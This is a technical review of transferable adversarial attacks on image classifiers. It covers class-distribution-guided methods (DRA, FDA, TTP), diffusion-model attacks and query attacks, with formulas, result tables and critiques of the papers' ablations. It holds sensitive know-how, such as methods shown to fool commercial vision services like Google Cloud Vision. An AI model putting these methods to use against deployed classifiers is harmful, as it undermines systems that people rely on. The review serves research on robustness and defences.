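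A time limit would particularly disadvantage Carlini-Wagner, which needs far more gradient computations than DeepFool. *TREND* ran Carlini-Wagner for only 100 steps, so the attack may have produced longer perturbations than a full run would. DeepFool would finish well within the limit, and an attacker could use the remaining time to extend the perturbation to the full budget or repeat the search on transformed copies of the image. Until someone tests DeepFool this way, with perturbations as long as its competitors', its low transfer rates apply to the attack as designed and are weak evidence about the directions it finds.

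## Transfer experiments with attacks guided by class distributions

Three methods use class distributions to find perturbations that transfer. The Distribution-Relevant Attack (DRA) of Zhu and colleagues fine-tunes the surrogate, and the feature-distribution attack (FDA) in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* uses the surrogate's inner layers. In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) train a generator network to output altered images directly. All three methods transfer far better than PGD at an L-infinity budget of 16/255, but none of the papers compares them with DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the class distribution.

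### Scores and Langevin sampling

The score of a distribution is the gradient of its log density, ∇ log p(x), and points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the score is (μ − x)/σ², which always points towards the mean. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, for example, it is −3 at x = 5 and +1 at x = 1.

Langevin sampling uses the score to draw samples from a distribution. Each step follows the score and adds noise:

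x(t+1) = x(t) + α · ∇ log p(x(t) | y) + √(2α) · z,

where z is standard normal noise. With α = 0.1, the first step from x = 5 moves the point by −0.3 on average, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.45. After many steps the point wanders around 2 with a standard deviation close to 1, as a sample from the distribution should. Some image generators learn the score from data and use this procedure to turn noise into pictures.

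Zhu and colleagues' attack uses the score in the same way, moving an image against its own class's score or along another class's.

In the earlier two-feature problem, the positive class's score is (2 − x1, −400 · x2) and the negative class's is (−2 − x1, −400 · x2). At (2, 0), the negative class's score is (−4, 0), so a targeted attack moves along feature 1 and crosses both models' boundaries at the same point. The untargeted version is less reliable. At (1.5, 0.01), it moves against the positive class's score, in the direction (−0.5, 4). This makes the input less typical of the positive class, but both models become more confident that it is positive. At (1.5, −0.01), the same rule lowers feature 2 and makes both models less confident.

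### Fine-tuning the surrogate to follow the score

Fine-tuning reduces the mismatch between the gradient of the surrogate's log probability and the score, which Zhu and colleagues measure as

DCG = E ‖∇ log p_θ(y | x) − ∇ log p(x | y)‖²,

where p_θ(y | x) is the surrogate's probability for the correct class and E is the average over the data. Multiplying out the square gives three terms. The squared length of the true score does not depend on the surrogate, so training can ignore it. The squared length of the surrogate's gradient is easy to compute. The cross term, which multiplies the two gradients together, still contains the unknown score.

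Integration by parts solves this problem. Since p · ∇ log p = ∇p, the average product of the two gradients equals minus the average of the surrogate's summed second derivatives, provided the density falls to zero far from the data. The loss becomes

L_DCG = E ‖∇ log p_θ(y | x)‖² + 2 · E[tr H(x)],

where H(x) is the matrix of second derivatives of log p_θ(y | x) and tr H, its trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Computing the trace exactly would take a number of backward passes proportional to the number of pixel values. Zhu and colleagues instead compute vᵀHv for one random vector v per image, which gives the right answer on average at a small fixed cost.

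A one-dimensional example shows what each term does. Suppose a class has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its score is −x, and the surrogate's gradient is −a · x. The squared-gradient term averages a² and the trace term −2a. Their sum, a² − 2a, is smallest at a = 1, where the surrogate's gradient equals the true score. The squared-gradient term alone is smallest at a = 0, where the surrogate is flat, so the trace term is needed to recover the score.

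Fine-tuning minimises the usual classification loss plus λ · L_DCG, with λ = 6, for 20 passes through the ImageNet training set. For ResNet-50, each pass takes 8 hours on a Tesla V100 graphics card, so the full run takes 160 hours. The network's accuracy falls from 76.1% to 61.1%. Some drop is expected, because even a perfect classifier's gradient does not equal the class score.

The attack is then ordinary PGD on the fine-tuned surrogate. If the match is good, lowering the true class's probability moves the image out of its class distribution, and raising a target class's probability moves it into that class's distribution. PGD leaves out the Langevin noise, uses only the sign of the gradient and keeps every pixel within 16/255 of its original value. It therefore moves the image in roughly the right direction but does not produce a sample from the target class.

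### Untargeted results

Zhu and colleagues ran each attack for 10 steps on 5,000 ImageNet validation images that all the surrogates classified correctly. The table shows the success rates of untargeted attacks with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Attack | VGG19 | DenseNet-121 | Inception v3 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 53.0% | 55.6% | 20.9% | 3.8% |
| MI (adds momentum) | 64.9% | 73.5% | 39.1% | 13.3% |
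| SGM (reweights gradients through skip connections) | 82.7% | 83.6% | 53.7% | 18.8% |
| IR (reduces interactions between parts of the perturbation) | 82.5% | 84.4% | 54.6% | 17.8% |
| DRA | 98.3% | 99.6% | 95.6% | 58.5% |

Many of the success rates for the DenseNet-121 surrogate differ between two of the paper's tables. PGD's rate on ResNet-152, for example, is 52.8% in one and 43.8% in the other. Its rates on several other targets also differ, as do some of the rates for MI and DI. Zhu and colleagues put the standard deviation below 1%, so chance doesn't explain the differences. DRA's rates are the same in both tables and higher than all the others, so its ranking isn't affected.

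The choice of surrogate affected transfer much more than the choice of attack algorithm. On the ordinary ResNet-50, PGD and five later gradient methods produced examples that fooled Inception v3 between 21% and 54% of the time. On the fine-tuned ResNet-50, the same six methods reached 93% to 97%. Running DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on the fine-tuned surrogate would be the most direct way to combine them with DRA, but Zhu and colleagues did not try it.

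DRA's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Attacks made on ResNet-18 and transferred to VGG19 succeeded on 62.0% of images with DRA, 48.4% with SGM and 43.5% with PGD. Both the dataset and the budget differ from the ImageNet test, so this result doesn't show how much each contributes to the smaller gap.

DRA also worked on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial system. Zhu and colleagues counted an untargeted attack as successful if the labels the service returned included neither the true class nor one close to it in meaning. DRA succeeded on 86.6% of 500 images and PGD on 50.6%. DRA also had a high average in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which shows that its large improvement doesn't depend on the original test setup.

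### Targeted results and defended networks

For targeted attacks, Zhu and colleagues used ten target classes and 300 steps. They compared DRA with the logit attack and two trained generators, CDA and TTP (Transferable Targeted Perturbations, from Naseer and colleagues).

| Attack | ResNet-50 to VGG19 | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to Inception v3 | VGG19 to DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
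| PGD | 1.4% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Logit attack | 70.8% | 57.8% | 15.5% | 13.8% |
| CDA | 73.6% | 75.4% | 35.2% | 17.3% |
| TTP | 81.1% | 83.7% | 46.5% | 46.6% |
| DRA | 87.8% | 94.2% | 75.9% | 85.7% |

The logit attack is a better baseline than PGD here. For the VGG19 and DenseNet-121 surrogates, the PGD figures match those published by Naseer and colleagues to two decimal places. Zhu and colleagues probably reused them. If so, PGD may have run for far fewer than 300 steps. DRA has a large lead even over the logit attack, especially when the surrogate and target have very different architectures.

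DRA also transferred to defended versions of ResNet-50. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, untargeted DRA fooled a network trained on stylised images 98.1% of the time, compared with 34.4% for PGD. Against a network adversarially trained with an L-infinity budget of 1/255, untargeted DRA succeeded on 63.2% of images, MI on 17.9% and PGD on 2.9%. Targeted DRA produced the chosen label on that network 24.2% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the logit attack. The attack budget was 16 times the one used in adversarial training, so these results do not show that DRA defeats the defence at the perturbation size it was trained to resist.

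The comparison with TTP on defended targets also has an error that favours TTP. The TTP figures listed for a ResNet-50 surrogate are those Naseer and colleagues reported for an ensemble of four ResNets. Against the network trained on stylised images, TTP reached 57.8% with the ensemble and 30.2% with ResNet-50 alone. DRA reached 88.6%, so its advantage over TTP with the same surrogate is larger than the paper's table shows. For two of the figures that match across the two papers, the papers also give different L2 training budgets for the defended networks, so the L2 comparison is unreliable.

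### Whether the images left the distribution

Zhu and colleagues' evidence that DRA moves images out of the data distribution is the Energy score mentioned earlier:

log Σ exp(f_i(x)), summed over all classes i.

Natural images tend to get high scores and unfamiliar ones low scores. Untargeted DRA examples scored lower than clean images and PGD examples.

This is weak evidence about the data distribution, because the score depends on how an attack changes the label. A cat image with logits of 4.1 for cat, 3.6 for dog and 0.2 for fox has a score of 4.6. Lowering the cat logit to 2 changes the label to "dog" and reduces the score to 3.8. Raising the dog logit to 10 instead produces the same label but increases the score to 10. PGD can raise a wrong class's logit very high on its own surrogate, so its examples may look typical by this measure even if they are unlike any natural image. A density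 model trained separately from the classifiers would give a better test.

### The Intrinsic Adversarial Attack

*Rethinking Adversarial Transferability from a Data Distribution Perspective* introduces a related method, the Intrinsic Adversarial Attack (IAA). The method grew out of the observation that some images fool several models when a little random noise is added, and that adversarial examples made from these images transfer unusually well. The paper hypothesizes that these images lie in low-density regions, where models have had little training. This is almost the opposite of the argument in *TRS* that accurate classifiers have similar boundaries where the data are dense.

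IAA is intended to align the attack with directions in which the data density falls. It smooths the surrogate's activation function (the non-linear step in each layer) and reduces the influence of the later layers. The abstract reports better transfer than earlier methods in all cases. But smoothing the activations also smooths the network's gradients, so, as with DRA, the improvement may come from smoother gradients rather than from the alignment.

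### Attacking the distribution of inner features

FDA uses the features in an inner layer of the surrogate instead of its output. For each chosen layer l and class c, Inkawhich and colleagues train a small auxiliary network to estimate the probability that an image's features, f_l(x), come from class c. The network has two hidden layers of 200 units. The basic attack towards class t then solves

maximise p(t | f_l(x + δ)) subject to: ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

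A variant called FDA+ms also minimises the probability of the original class s:

maximise 0.8 · p(t | f_l(x + δ)) − 0.2 · p(s | f_l(x + δ)).

FDA+fd instead adds a reward for moving the features away from where they started:

maximise p(t | f_l(x + δ)) + η · ‖f_l(x + δ) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖, with η = 10⁻⁶.

All three attacks take ten gradient steps with momentum.

FDA models class distributions only in a limited sense. The auxiliary network separates features of class t from those of all other classes, but doesn't measure how common the features are within class t. It can give a probability near 1 to features unlike those of any real image, just as a classifier can be confident about an unnatural input.

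The main test limited perturbations to 16/255 and used only images that both models had labelled correctly. The table shows how often the target model gave the label the attack aimed for when Inkawhich and colleagues picked that label at random from all 1,000 classes.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 to VGG19 | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
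| PGD | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Momentum attack | 2.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| FDA | 18.1% | 15.5% | 12.6% | 6.9% |
| FDA+ms | 23.4% | 21.7% | 15.9% | 10.2% |
| FDA+fd | 30.9% | 29.0% | 24.3% | 15.9% |

FDA+fd does surprisingly well given that its extra term has a weight of only one-millionth. This is probably because the class term's gradient nearly vanishes once the auxiliary network is confident. The attack uses only the signs of its accumulated gradient, so it can then follow even a tiny extra term.

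Attacks on early layers caused many errors on the target model but seldom produced the chosen label. Attacks on the last layers changed the surrogate's output strongly but transferred less well. Attacks on layers in between worked best, and the best layer for a given surrogate was the same for every target. Just after that layer, the auxiliary networks' predictions began to agree much more closely with the surrogate's output. Inkawhich and colleagues interpret this as the point where features change from task-specific to model-specific.

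Transfer also depended on the surrogate's features. In a smaller test with ten classes, the best attack averaged 34% targeted success from DenseNet-121, 18% from ResNet-50 and only 2.3% from VGG19. Moving features from one class's region to another's took fewer steps on VGG19, which suggests that its classes overlap more. The attack can then raise the auxiliary network's score for the target class without raising other models' scores for that class much.

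### Generators that match the target class

TTP trains one generator for each target class. The generator receives an ordinary image and outputs an altered one, which is then smoothed and clipped to the budget. It learns to make the surrogate, a fixed pretrained network, respond to the altered images as it does to real images of the target class. Training uses 50,000 source images and 1,300 images of the target class.

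Let P′ be the surrogate's softmax output for an altered image and Q its output for a target-class image. The main loss is a symmetric Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

L = KL(P′ ‖ Q) + KL(Q ‖ P′), where KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P_j · log(P_j / Q_j).

If the altered image gives (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and the target image gives (0.9, 0.08, 0.02), the two terms are 0.51 and 0.37, and the loss is their sum, 0.88. The loss is zero when the two outputs are identical. A second loss makes the same comparison for rotated, cropped or recoloured copies of the source images. A third makes the pattern of similarities among altered images in a batch resemble that among target images.

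Naseer and colleagues present TTP as an alternative to attacks that depend on class boundaries. But a surrogate trained with ImageNet labels outputs 1,000 class logits, so the term KL(Q ‖ P′) has the same gradient as cross-entropy with the surrogate's predictions for target images as soft labels. The formula also averages comparisons between pairs of images rather than comparing the two distributions as wholes. With such a surrogate, TTP's loss is closer to an ordinary targeted loss than its description suggests.

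Targeted attacks can transfer without knowledge of the surrogate's class boundaries. The stronger evidence for this comes from a surrogate trained with MoCo, which learns features by comparing images with one another and uses no labels or class boundaries. Generators trained on MoCo features still transferred better than GAP and CDA, two earlier generators whose surrogates had learned from labels.

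The table shows targeted success rates on 49,950 ImageNet validation images per target class, averaged over ten classes, with a budget of 16/255. GAP uses cross-entropy, and CDA uses a version of it that compares the outputs for the altered and original images.

| Attack | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG19 | VGG19 to DenseNet-121 | VGG19 to ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1.4% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
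| Po+Trip | 19.4% | 12.0% | 4.6% | 3.2% |
| GAP | 71.7% | 58.5% | 16.2% | 15.8% |
| CDA | 73.6% | 64.6% | 16.3% | 16.2% |
| TTP | 81.6% | 78.2% | 45.8% | 45.9% |

When ResNet-50 is the source model, most of the improvement over Po+Trip comes from using a generator, since GAP and CDA achieve it without a distribution-matching loss. TTP's additions matter much more when the source is VGG19, where they nearly triple the success rate.

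A separate test used the same ten classes as the FDA test. In transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, FDA+fd reached 21.0%, a later version of FDA that attacks several layers reached 48.3%, and TTP reached 84.4%. But TTP needs a new generator for every target class, while one fine-tuned DRA surrogate works for all of them.

TTP did less well in Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, where it averaged 29.9% across 13 models with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, still about twice the logit attack's average. It did best on targets with architectures similar to the surrogate's. M3D, a later generator method that reduces disagreement between surrogates, had a higher average.

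### Baselines and perturbation sizes

| Method | Baselines | DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner tested? | L-infinity budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRA | PGD, MI, DI, TI, NI, SI, ILA, SGM and IR; for targeted attacks, also the logit attack, CDA and TTP | No | Mainly 16/255, with some smaller budgets |
| FDA | PGD, a momentum attack and Activation Attack, which copies the features of one target image | No | 16/255 targeted; 4/255 and 8/255 untargeted |
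| TTP | PGD, MI, two versions of DI, Po+Trip, Activation Attack, FDA, GAP and CDA | No | 16/255 and 32/255 |

The DRA and FDA papers cite DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner only as background, so the attacks can be compared only indirectly, through PGD. In Ravikumar and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner at κ = 0 transferred far less often than PGD, while DRA and FDA transfer far more often than PGD on ImageNet. DRA and FDA would therefore almost certainly transfer more often than both minimum-norm attacks as those attacks are normally run. However, much of the difference could come from perturbation size, because DeepFool's average L-infinity perturbation on CIFAR-10 was only about a tenth to a fifth of 16/255. The comparison with Carlini-Wagner at a high κ is less certain, because that attack sometimes transferred better than PGD in the CIFAR-10 tests.

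### Class distribution or smoother gradients

The squared-gradient term in DRA's loss is an established training method called input gradient regularisation, which makes the surrogate smoother and uses no information about the class density. Only the trace term brings in the score, but Zhu and colleagues did not run the obvious ablation of fine-tuning the surrogate without it. They varied λ and found that transfer fell sharply when λ was negative, rose when it was positive and fell again when it was too large. λ multiplies both terms, so this result can't separate their effects.

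Their other control compares DRA with three fine-tuning methods meant to improve accuracy. PGD examples made on the resulting ResNet-50s fooled Inception v3 between 16% and 28% of the time, compared with 21% for the original network and 96% for DRA. Extra training and higher accuracy therefore don't explain the improvement. But these methods aren't designed to smooth the surrogate's gradients, so the control doesn't test the main alternative explanation, that smoother gradients improve transfer.

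Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain transfer by the surrogate's smoothness, measured by the largest curvature of its loss, and the similarity between its gradients and the target's. Adversarial training with a small budget improved transfer, but a large budget reduced it. As the budget grew, the surrogate became smoother, but its gradients became less similar to the target's. They obtained some of the best surrogates by combining input gradient regularisation with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly.

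So half of DRA's loss can contribute to transfer without any model of the data distribution. The earlier test with an adversarially trained Swin-B also suggests this. Replacing an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate with this model improved PGD's transfer by an amount comparable to DRA's improvement, although the two surrogates also differed in architecture.

However, DRA may do more than smooth the surrogate. The classification loss is −log p_θ(y | x), so lowering the trace term raises the total curvature of that loss at the training images, which works against smoothness as Zhang and colleagues measure it. Zhu and colleagues don't report their surrogate's curvature, and the formula alone doesn't show which term has the larger effect. They report that perturbations made on different DRA surrogates are more similar to one another than PGD perturbations made on different ordinary networks. But this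 similarity is between fine-tuned surrogates, and the target in a real attack is an ordinary network.

FDA includes a more informative ablation for untargeted attacks, which compares a version that lowers the auxiliary network's probability for the original class with one that ignores classes and moves the features as far as possible from their starting point. The class-based version often did worse than the ordinary momentum attack. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, the version without classes was the best of all by a small margin. Combining the two was usually best, with an average error rate of 37% at 4/255 and 79% at 8/255, 9 and 27 percentage points above the best baseline. For untargeted transfer, disrupting the features at the right layer seems to matter more than moving them out of the original class's distribution.

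TTP's ablation is stronger evidence that matching the class distribution helps. With a VGG16 trained on stylised images as the target, distribution matching alone achieved more than twice the success rates of GAP and CDA. Adding transformed copies of the images produced another large increase, which has more to do with reducing overfitting than with the target class. The choice of surrogate also mattered. With the same target-class images, replacing one VGG19 with four VGG networks raised success on DenseNet-121 from 45.8% to 71.4%. The surrogate should have made little difference if the generator had learned the true distribution of the class.

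Adding a distribution to an attack's objective is also not enough for good transfer. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) samples images that are likely under both a distribution around a chosen concept and a distribution defined by the attacked classifier. Its examples transfer considerably less often than those of methods designed for transfer, including Zhu and colleagues'. According to the paper, this may be because images likely under both distributions are unlikely under a second classifier's distribution. Widening the concept's distribution improved transfer, but the methods designed for transfer still did better.

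The evidence for a distributional cause is therefore stronger for targeted than for untargeted attacks. A targeted attack needs some information about the chosen class, and the MoCo result shows that features learned without labels can provide it. For untargeted DRA, a better surrogate gradient is the simpler explanation. A direct test could fine-tune three copies of the same ResNet-50, one with the full DRA loss, one with only its squared-gradient term and one with small-budget adversarial training, then run PGD on each with the same budget and targets.

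## Experiments with attacks that keep images natural

Some in-distribution attacks drop the limit on pixel changes and use a generative model to keep the altered image plausible. They can then change colour, texture or shape much more than DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner would. This makes it harder to compare success rates and to tell whether the altered image still belongs to its original class.

### The adversarial distribution

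Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, describe a targeted attack as drawing samples from a probability distribution. For an original image x and a target class t, the distribution is

p_adv(x′ | x, t) ∝ p_vic(x′ | t) · p_dis(x′ | x).

The "victim" term, p_vic, is high where the attacked classifier predicts t. The "distance" term, p_dis, is high where x′ resembles the original. A sample is likely only if both terms are reasonably high.

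The usual choices are p_vic ∝ exp(−c · g(x′)), where g is a penalty such as the Carlini-Wagner one, and p_dis ∝ exp(−‖x′ − x‖²), which is a Gaussian centred on the original image. Taking the negative logarithm of the product gives

−log p_adv = ‖x′ − x‖² + c · g(x′) + constant.

This is the Carlini-Wagner objective, so the image that minimises the objective is also the most probable image under p_adv.

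Sampling still gives different results from minimising. In the earlier linear example, the boundary with fox is 0.75 from the image, and the penalty at distance s is 3 − 4s up to that boundary. With c = 1, the density peaks exactly on the boundary, but only about 58% of samples land past it, compared with about 95% with c = 10. An attacker who samples therefore has to discard the failures. Samples also tend to lie far from the peak when there are many pixels. For example, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel peaks at the original MNIST digit, but its typical samples are about 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 away.

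The only data the Gaussian uses is the original image. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a generative model trained or fine-tuned around that image, which makes the attack in-distribution. The model imposes a soft penalty on implausible images, whereas the earlier definition sets a minimum density.

In the earlier two-feature problem, suppose that the distance term is a Gaussian centered on (2, 0) with the data's standard deviations, which are 1 for feature 1 and 0.05 for feature 2. The most probable point on the surrogate's boundary is then (0.4, −0.04), where feature 2 is less than one standard deviation from its mean. The perturbation that reaches this point needs to be only 11% longer to reach the target's boundary, whereas DeepFool's has to become almost twice as long. However, it is already eight times as long as DeepFool's, and the label-change objection is stronger because the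 chance that the positive class is still correct falls to 83%.

### Carlini-Wagner with a different distance term

Zhang and colleagues' MNIST experiment includes the most direct comparison with Carlini-Wagner. ProbCW combines the Gaussian distance term with the Carlini-Wagner logit penalty at κ = 0. The generative version keeps the penalty but replaces the Gaussian with an energy-based model, which assigns each image an energy E(x) and a density proportional to exp(−E(x)). For each digit, the researchers trained this model on shifted, rotated and smoothly distorted copies, so the attacker decides in advance which changes preserve the class.

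The surrogate was an adversarially trained network called MadryNet. The other baselines were PGD and stAdv, which moves pixels instead of changing their values. Zhang and colleagues made 1,800 targeted examples with each method, tuning it so that about 90% of them would still look like the original digit. Five annotators then classified the examples, with ten seconds for each.

| Test | PGD | ProbCW | stAdv | Generative version |
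|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators chose the original class | 88.4% | 89.3% | 90.1% | 92.6% |
| Success on the surrogate | 25.3% | 30.2% | 29.4% | 100.0% |
| Transfer to MadryNet without adversarial training | 15.1% | 17.4% | 16.3% | 61.4% |
| Transfer to an ordinary ResNet | 10.2% | 10.9% | 12.5% | 24.3% |

The generative version reaches 100% because it discards samples that do not fool the surrogate. From the many samples it draws, it keeps the successful ones that a second classifier and the energy model rate as most like the original. ProbCW reaches 30.2%, so it apparently had no such filter. If so, the two methods differ in both the distance term and the selection of samples.

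The filter also affects the transfer rates. If every ProbCW example that transferred had also fooled the surrogate, ProbCW's conditional transfer rate would be 58% (17.4/30.2) on the ordinary MadryNet and 36% on the ResNet. These upper limits are close to the generative version's 61.4% on the MadryNet and well above its 24.3% on the ResNet, so much of the generative version's apparent advantage in transfer may come from fooling the surrogate more often.

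The generative version is clearly better at fooling the surrogate while keeping digits readable. All its examples fool the surrogate, and 92.6% of them still look like the original digit to the annotators. For ProbCW, the share that does both can't exceed 30.2%. A filter might raise that figure, but Zhang and colleagues' sample images suggest a limit. When they tuned the methods until most examples barely fooled the classifier, ProbCW's digits had overlapping shadows, and many of the 1s took on the shape of the target class.

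### How an attack uses a diffusion model

For photographs, most recent attacks use a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. Training mixes a clean image x₀ with random noise z:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · z,

where a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises. A neural network learns to predict the noise from x_t. To generate an image, the model then works backwards:

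1. Start from random noise.
2. Predict the noise in the current image.
3. Use the prediction to estimate the clean image, x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · ẑ) / √a_t, where ẑ is the predicted noise.
4. Mix this estimate with slightly less noise than before, and return to the second step.

For example, a pixel of 0.8 mixed with noise of 1.2 at a_t = 0.25 becomes 1.44. Predicting the noise exactly recovers 0.8, but predicting 1.1 gives 0.97. Early estimates are therefore rough, and the model refines them over many steps. A text prompt can steer the predictions towards a chosen class.

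An attack usually starts from an existing photograph. DDIM, a version of the denoising procedure without random choices, can run in reverse to turn the photograph into a partly noisy version, then run forward to denoise it. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed representation called a latent, which a decoder turns back into pixels.

The attacker can intervene at several points in the denoising process. Zhang and colleagues shift every denoising step slightly in the direction that makes the classifier predict the target class. Some other attacks change the noisy latent once, and the remaining steps turn the change into plausible detail. Others alter the latent again after each step. Denoising pulls the result towards natural images, which helps to hide the attack but can also undo part of it.

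### From one photograph to a concept

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a diffusion model on each ImageNet photograph and attacked ResNet-50 with an untargeted cross-entropy penalty. On 1,000 images, they compared the results with those of four attacks that mainly change colour or texture. Annotators saw the original and altered photographs side by side and had to identify the altered one. If the two were indistinguishable, annotators would choose wrongly about 50% of the time.

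| Attack | Success on ResNet-50 | Average on five other undefended networks | Annotators chose the wrong photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 94.2% | 72.9% | 2.6% |
| cAdv | 93.3% | 60.8% | 16.9% |
| ColorFool | 90.4% | 57.8% | 6.7% |
| ACE | 91.2% | 57.6% | 11.2% |
| Diffusion model, c = 5 | 84.5% | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Diffusion model, c = 20 | 91.3% | 67.0% | 25.4% |

Raising c improved transfer but made the changes easier to notice. Even at c = 5, annotators identified the altered photograph about 69% of the time, though the competing attacks were more noticeable. NCF transferred best and was the easiest to detect. The test included no pixel-bounded attacks, so it doesn't show how noticeable these attacks are to people compared with PGD, DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner.

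*Concept-based Adversarial Attack* replaces the original image in p_dis with a concept, such as a particular corgi. The attacker collects several photographs of the dog, uses an image generator to add new poses and backgrounds, and fine-tunes a diffusion model on the whole set. The attack then produces a new picture of the corgi instead of altering an existing one. The single-image attack is the special case in which the set contains one photograph.

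The argument for this change is that a wider distance distribution overlaps more with the victim distribution, so more images can satisfy both. The paper proves that, under a condition on average distances, the KL divergence from the victim distribution to the distance distribution falls as the distance distribution widens. In the paper's measurements, the wider distribution was also closer to the victim distribution for every concept tested. But these measurements use the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which can behave differently, so they don't directly test the theorem.

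The experiment used 26 concepts and 30 target classes. With ten samples per attack, the concept version made ResNet-50 predict the target class in 97.8% of cases, compared with 59.2% for the single-image version and 84.2% for DiffAttack, an earlier diffusion attack. Targeted attacks still transferred poorly, with a best rate of 11.5% on another undefended network even when the target class only had to be among the top five predictions.

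The success rate on ResNet-50 is higher partly because this attack can choose any picture of the dog, while an ordinary attack has to make the classifier fail on a given photograph. That freedom may suit an attacker who controls what the camera sees, but not one who has to alter a fixed input. The targeted test is useful because a classifier's ordinary errors on unusual poses would seldom produce the chosen label.

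### IDATA and earlier diffusion attacks

*IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the memory needed to attack through many denoising steps. An ordinary attack stores the intermediate result of every step to compute the gradient. IDATA instead runs two linked copies of the latent, arranged so that each step can be reversed exactly, and recalculates the intermediate results when it needs them. In an ablation, this cut peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes with almost no effect on transfer.

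IDATA uses Stable Diffusion 2.0 with 50 steps. It takes the photograph back to the twentieth noise level, adds a perturbation to the latent, and denoises with the true class name as the prompt. It restricts the perturbation to low frequencies, which hold broad shapes. Over 20 iterations, it raises the surrogate's cross-entropy loss while limiting LPIPS, a distance between images based on neural network features.

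The test set contains 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, and the eleven classifiers include convolutional networks, transformers and MLP-Mixers (networks built from fully connected layers). The table gives the average error rate on the ten classifiers other than the surrogate. FID compares the feature statistics of a set of images with those of a reference set. Lower LPIPS and FID are better. The clean photographs have an FID of 57.8. PI-FGSM is a pixel-space gradient attack, and the other four baselines use diffusion models.

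| Attack | From ResNet-50 | From Inception v3 | From Swin-B | From Mixer-B | FID, ResNet-50 | LPIPS, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI-FGSM | 48.7% | 32.6% | 55.1% | 25.4% | 97.9 | 0.136 |
| VENOM | 55.6% | 36.1% | 51.5% | 52.1% | 80.2 | 0.169 |
| ACA | 60.5% | 36.7% | 64.2% | 55.2% | 76.6 | 0.378 |
| DiffAttack | 60.9% | 34.6% | 61.2% | 53.1% | 62.6 | 0.137 |
| DiffAdvMAP | 60.9% | 36.4% | 62.2% | 50.7% | 60.2 | 0.136 |
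| IDATA | 62.7% | 37.6% | 65.0% | 56.6% | 59.8 | 0.133 |

The figures above exclude the surrogate. The published averages for Inception v3 are about 4 to 6 points higher because they include it, even though the heading excludes it. The original caption labels the rates as accuracy, but they must be error rates, since clean photographs average 10.6%. This table counts errors on clean photographs as successes.

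IDATA has the highest average success rate for every surrogate, but its lead over the next attack is only 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points. It would take repeated runs to show that such small differences are reliable. IDATA has a clearer advantage over ACA in image quality, because ACA's LPIPS is almost three times as high at similar success rates.

In Pan and colleagues' ablation, restricting the perturbation to low frequencies lowered the full method's average success from 67.3% to 65.0% but made the change to the image less visible, improving LPIPS from 0.159 to 0.138. This is evidence against their claim that the restriction improves transfer, although it may still help at equal LPIPS.

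### Querying the target during denoising

The attack in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the transfer problem by querying the target for its output probabilities, the "scores" in the title. It therefore has more access to the target than IDATA does, and its results are not transfer rates.

The attack inverts each photograph over the last 5 of 20 denoising steps. It then tries small random changes to the latent and records how each one affects the target's log probability for the leading wrong class. The average of these changes, weighted by their effects, estimates the gradient, and the attack moves the latent in that direction before denoising continues. It makes 120 queries at each of six points, so it needs at most 720 per photograph.

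An optional addition uses the diffusion model's knowledge of classes. At each step, the predicted noise becomes

ẑ = z_u + w · (z_y − z_u) + s · (z_r − z_u),

where z_u is the prediction without a class name, z_y uses the original class and z_r uses the target's current runner-up class. The weight w keeps the image near its own class, while s pulls it towards the rival. The second pull makes this partly a class-distribution attack.

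Chen and colleagues used the same kind of photographs and the same eleven architectures as Pan and colleagues. The error rates below are 100% minus the accuracies Chen and colleagues reported. The query attack shown is Latent-ZOsignSGD, one of six query methods they adapted.

| Attack | Queries per image | Average error rate | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 0 | 60.6% | 65.4 | 0.143 |
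| ACA | 0 | 61.4% | 64.8 | 0.386 |
| APA-SG | 0 | 72.0% | 65.2 | 0.250 |
| APA-GC | 0 | 82.3% | 72.0 | 0.220 |
| Query attack | 360 | 78.7% | 59.4 | 0.108 |
| Query attack | 720 | 87.9% | 59.6 | 0.107 |
| Query attack with rival class, s = 2.5 | 725 | 93.9% | 67.4 | 0.164 |

The query attack needs more than 360 queries to overtake APA-GC, the strongest transfer attack, but it has lower FID and LPIPS even with fewer queries. An attacker who can't query the target would still need a transfer attack such as APA-GC.

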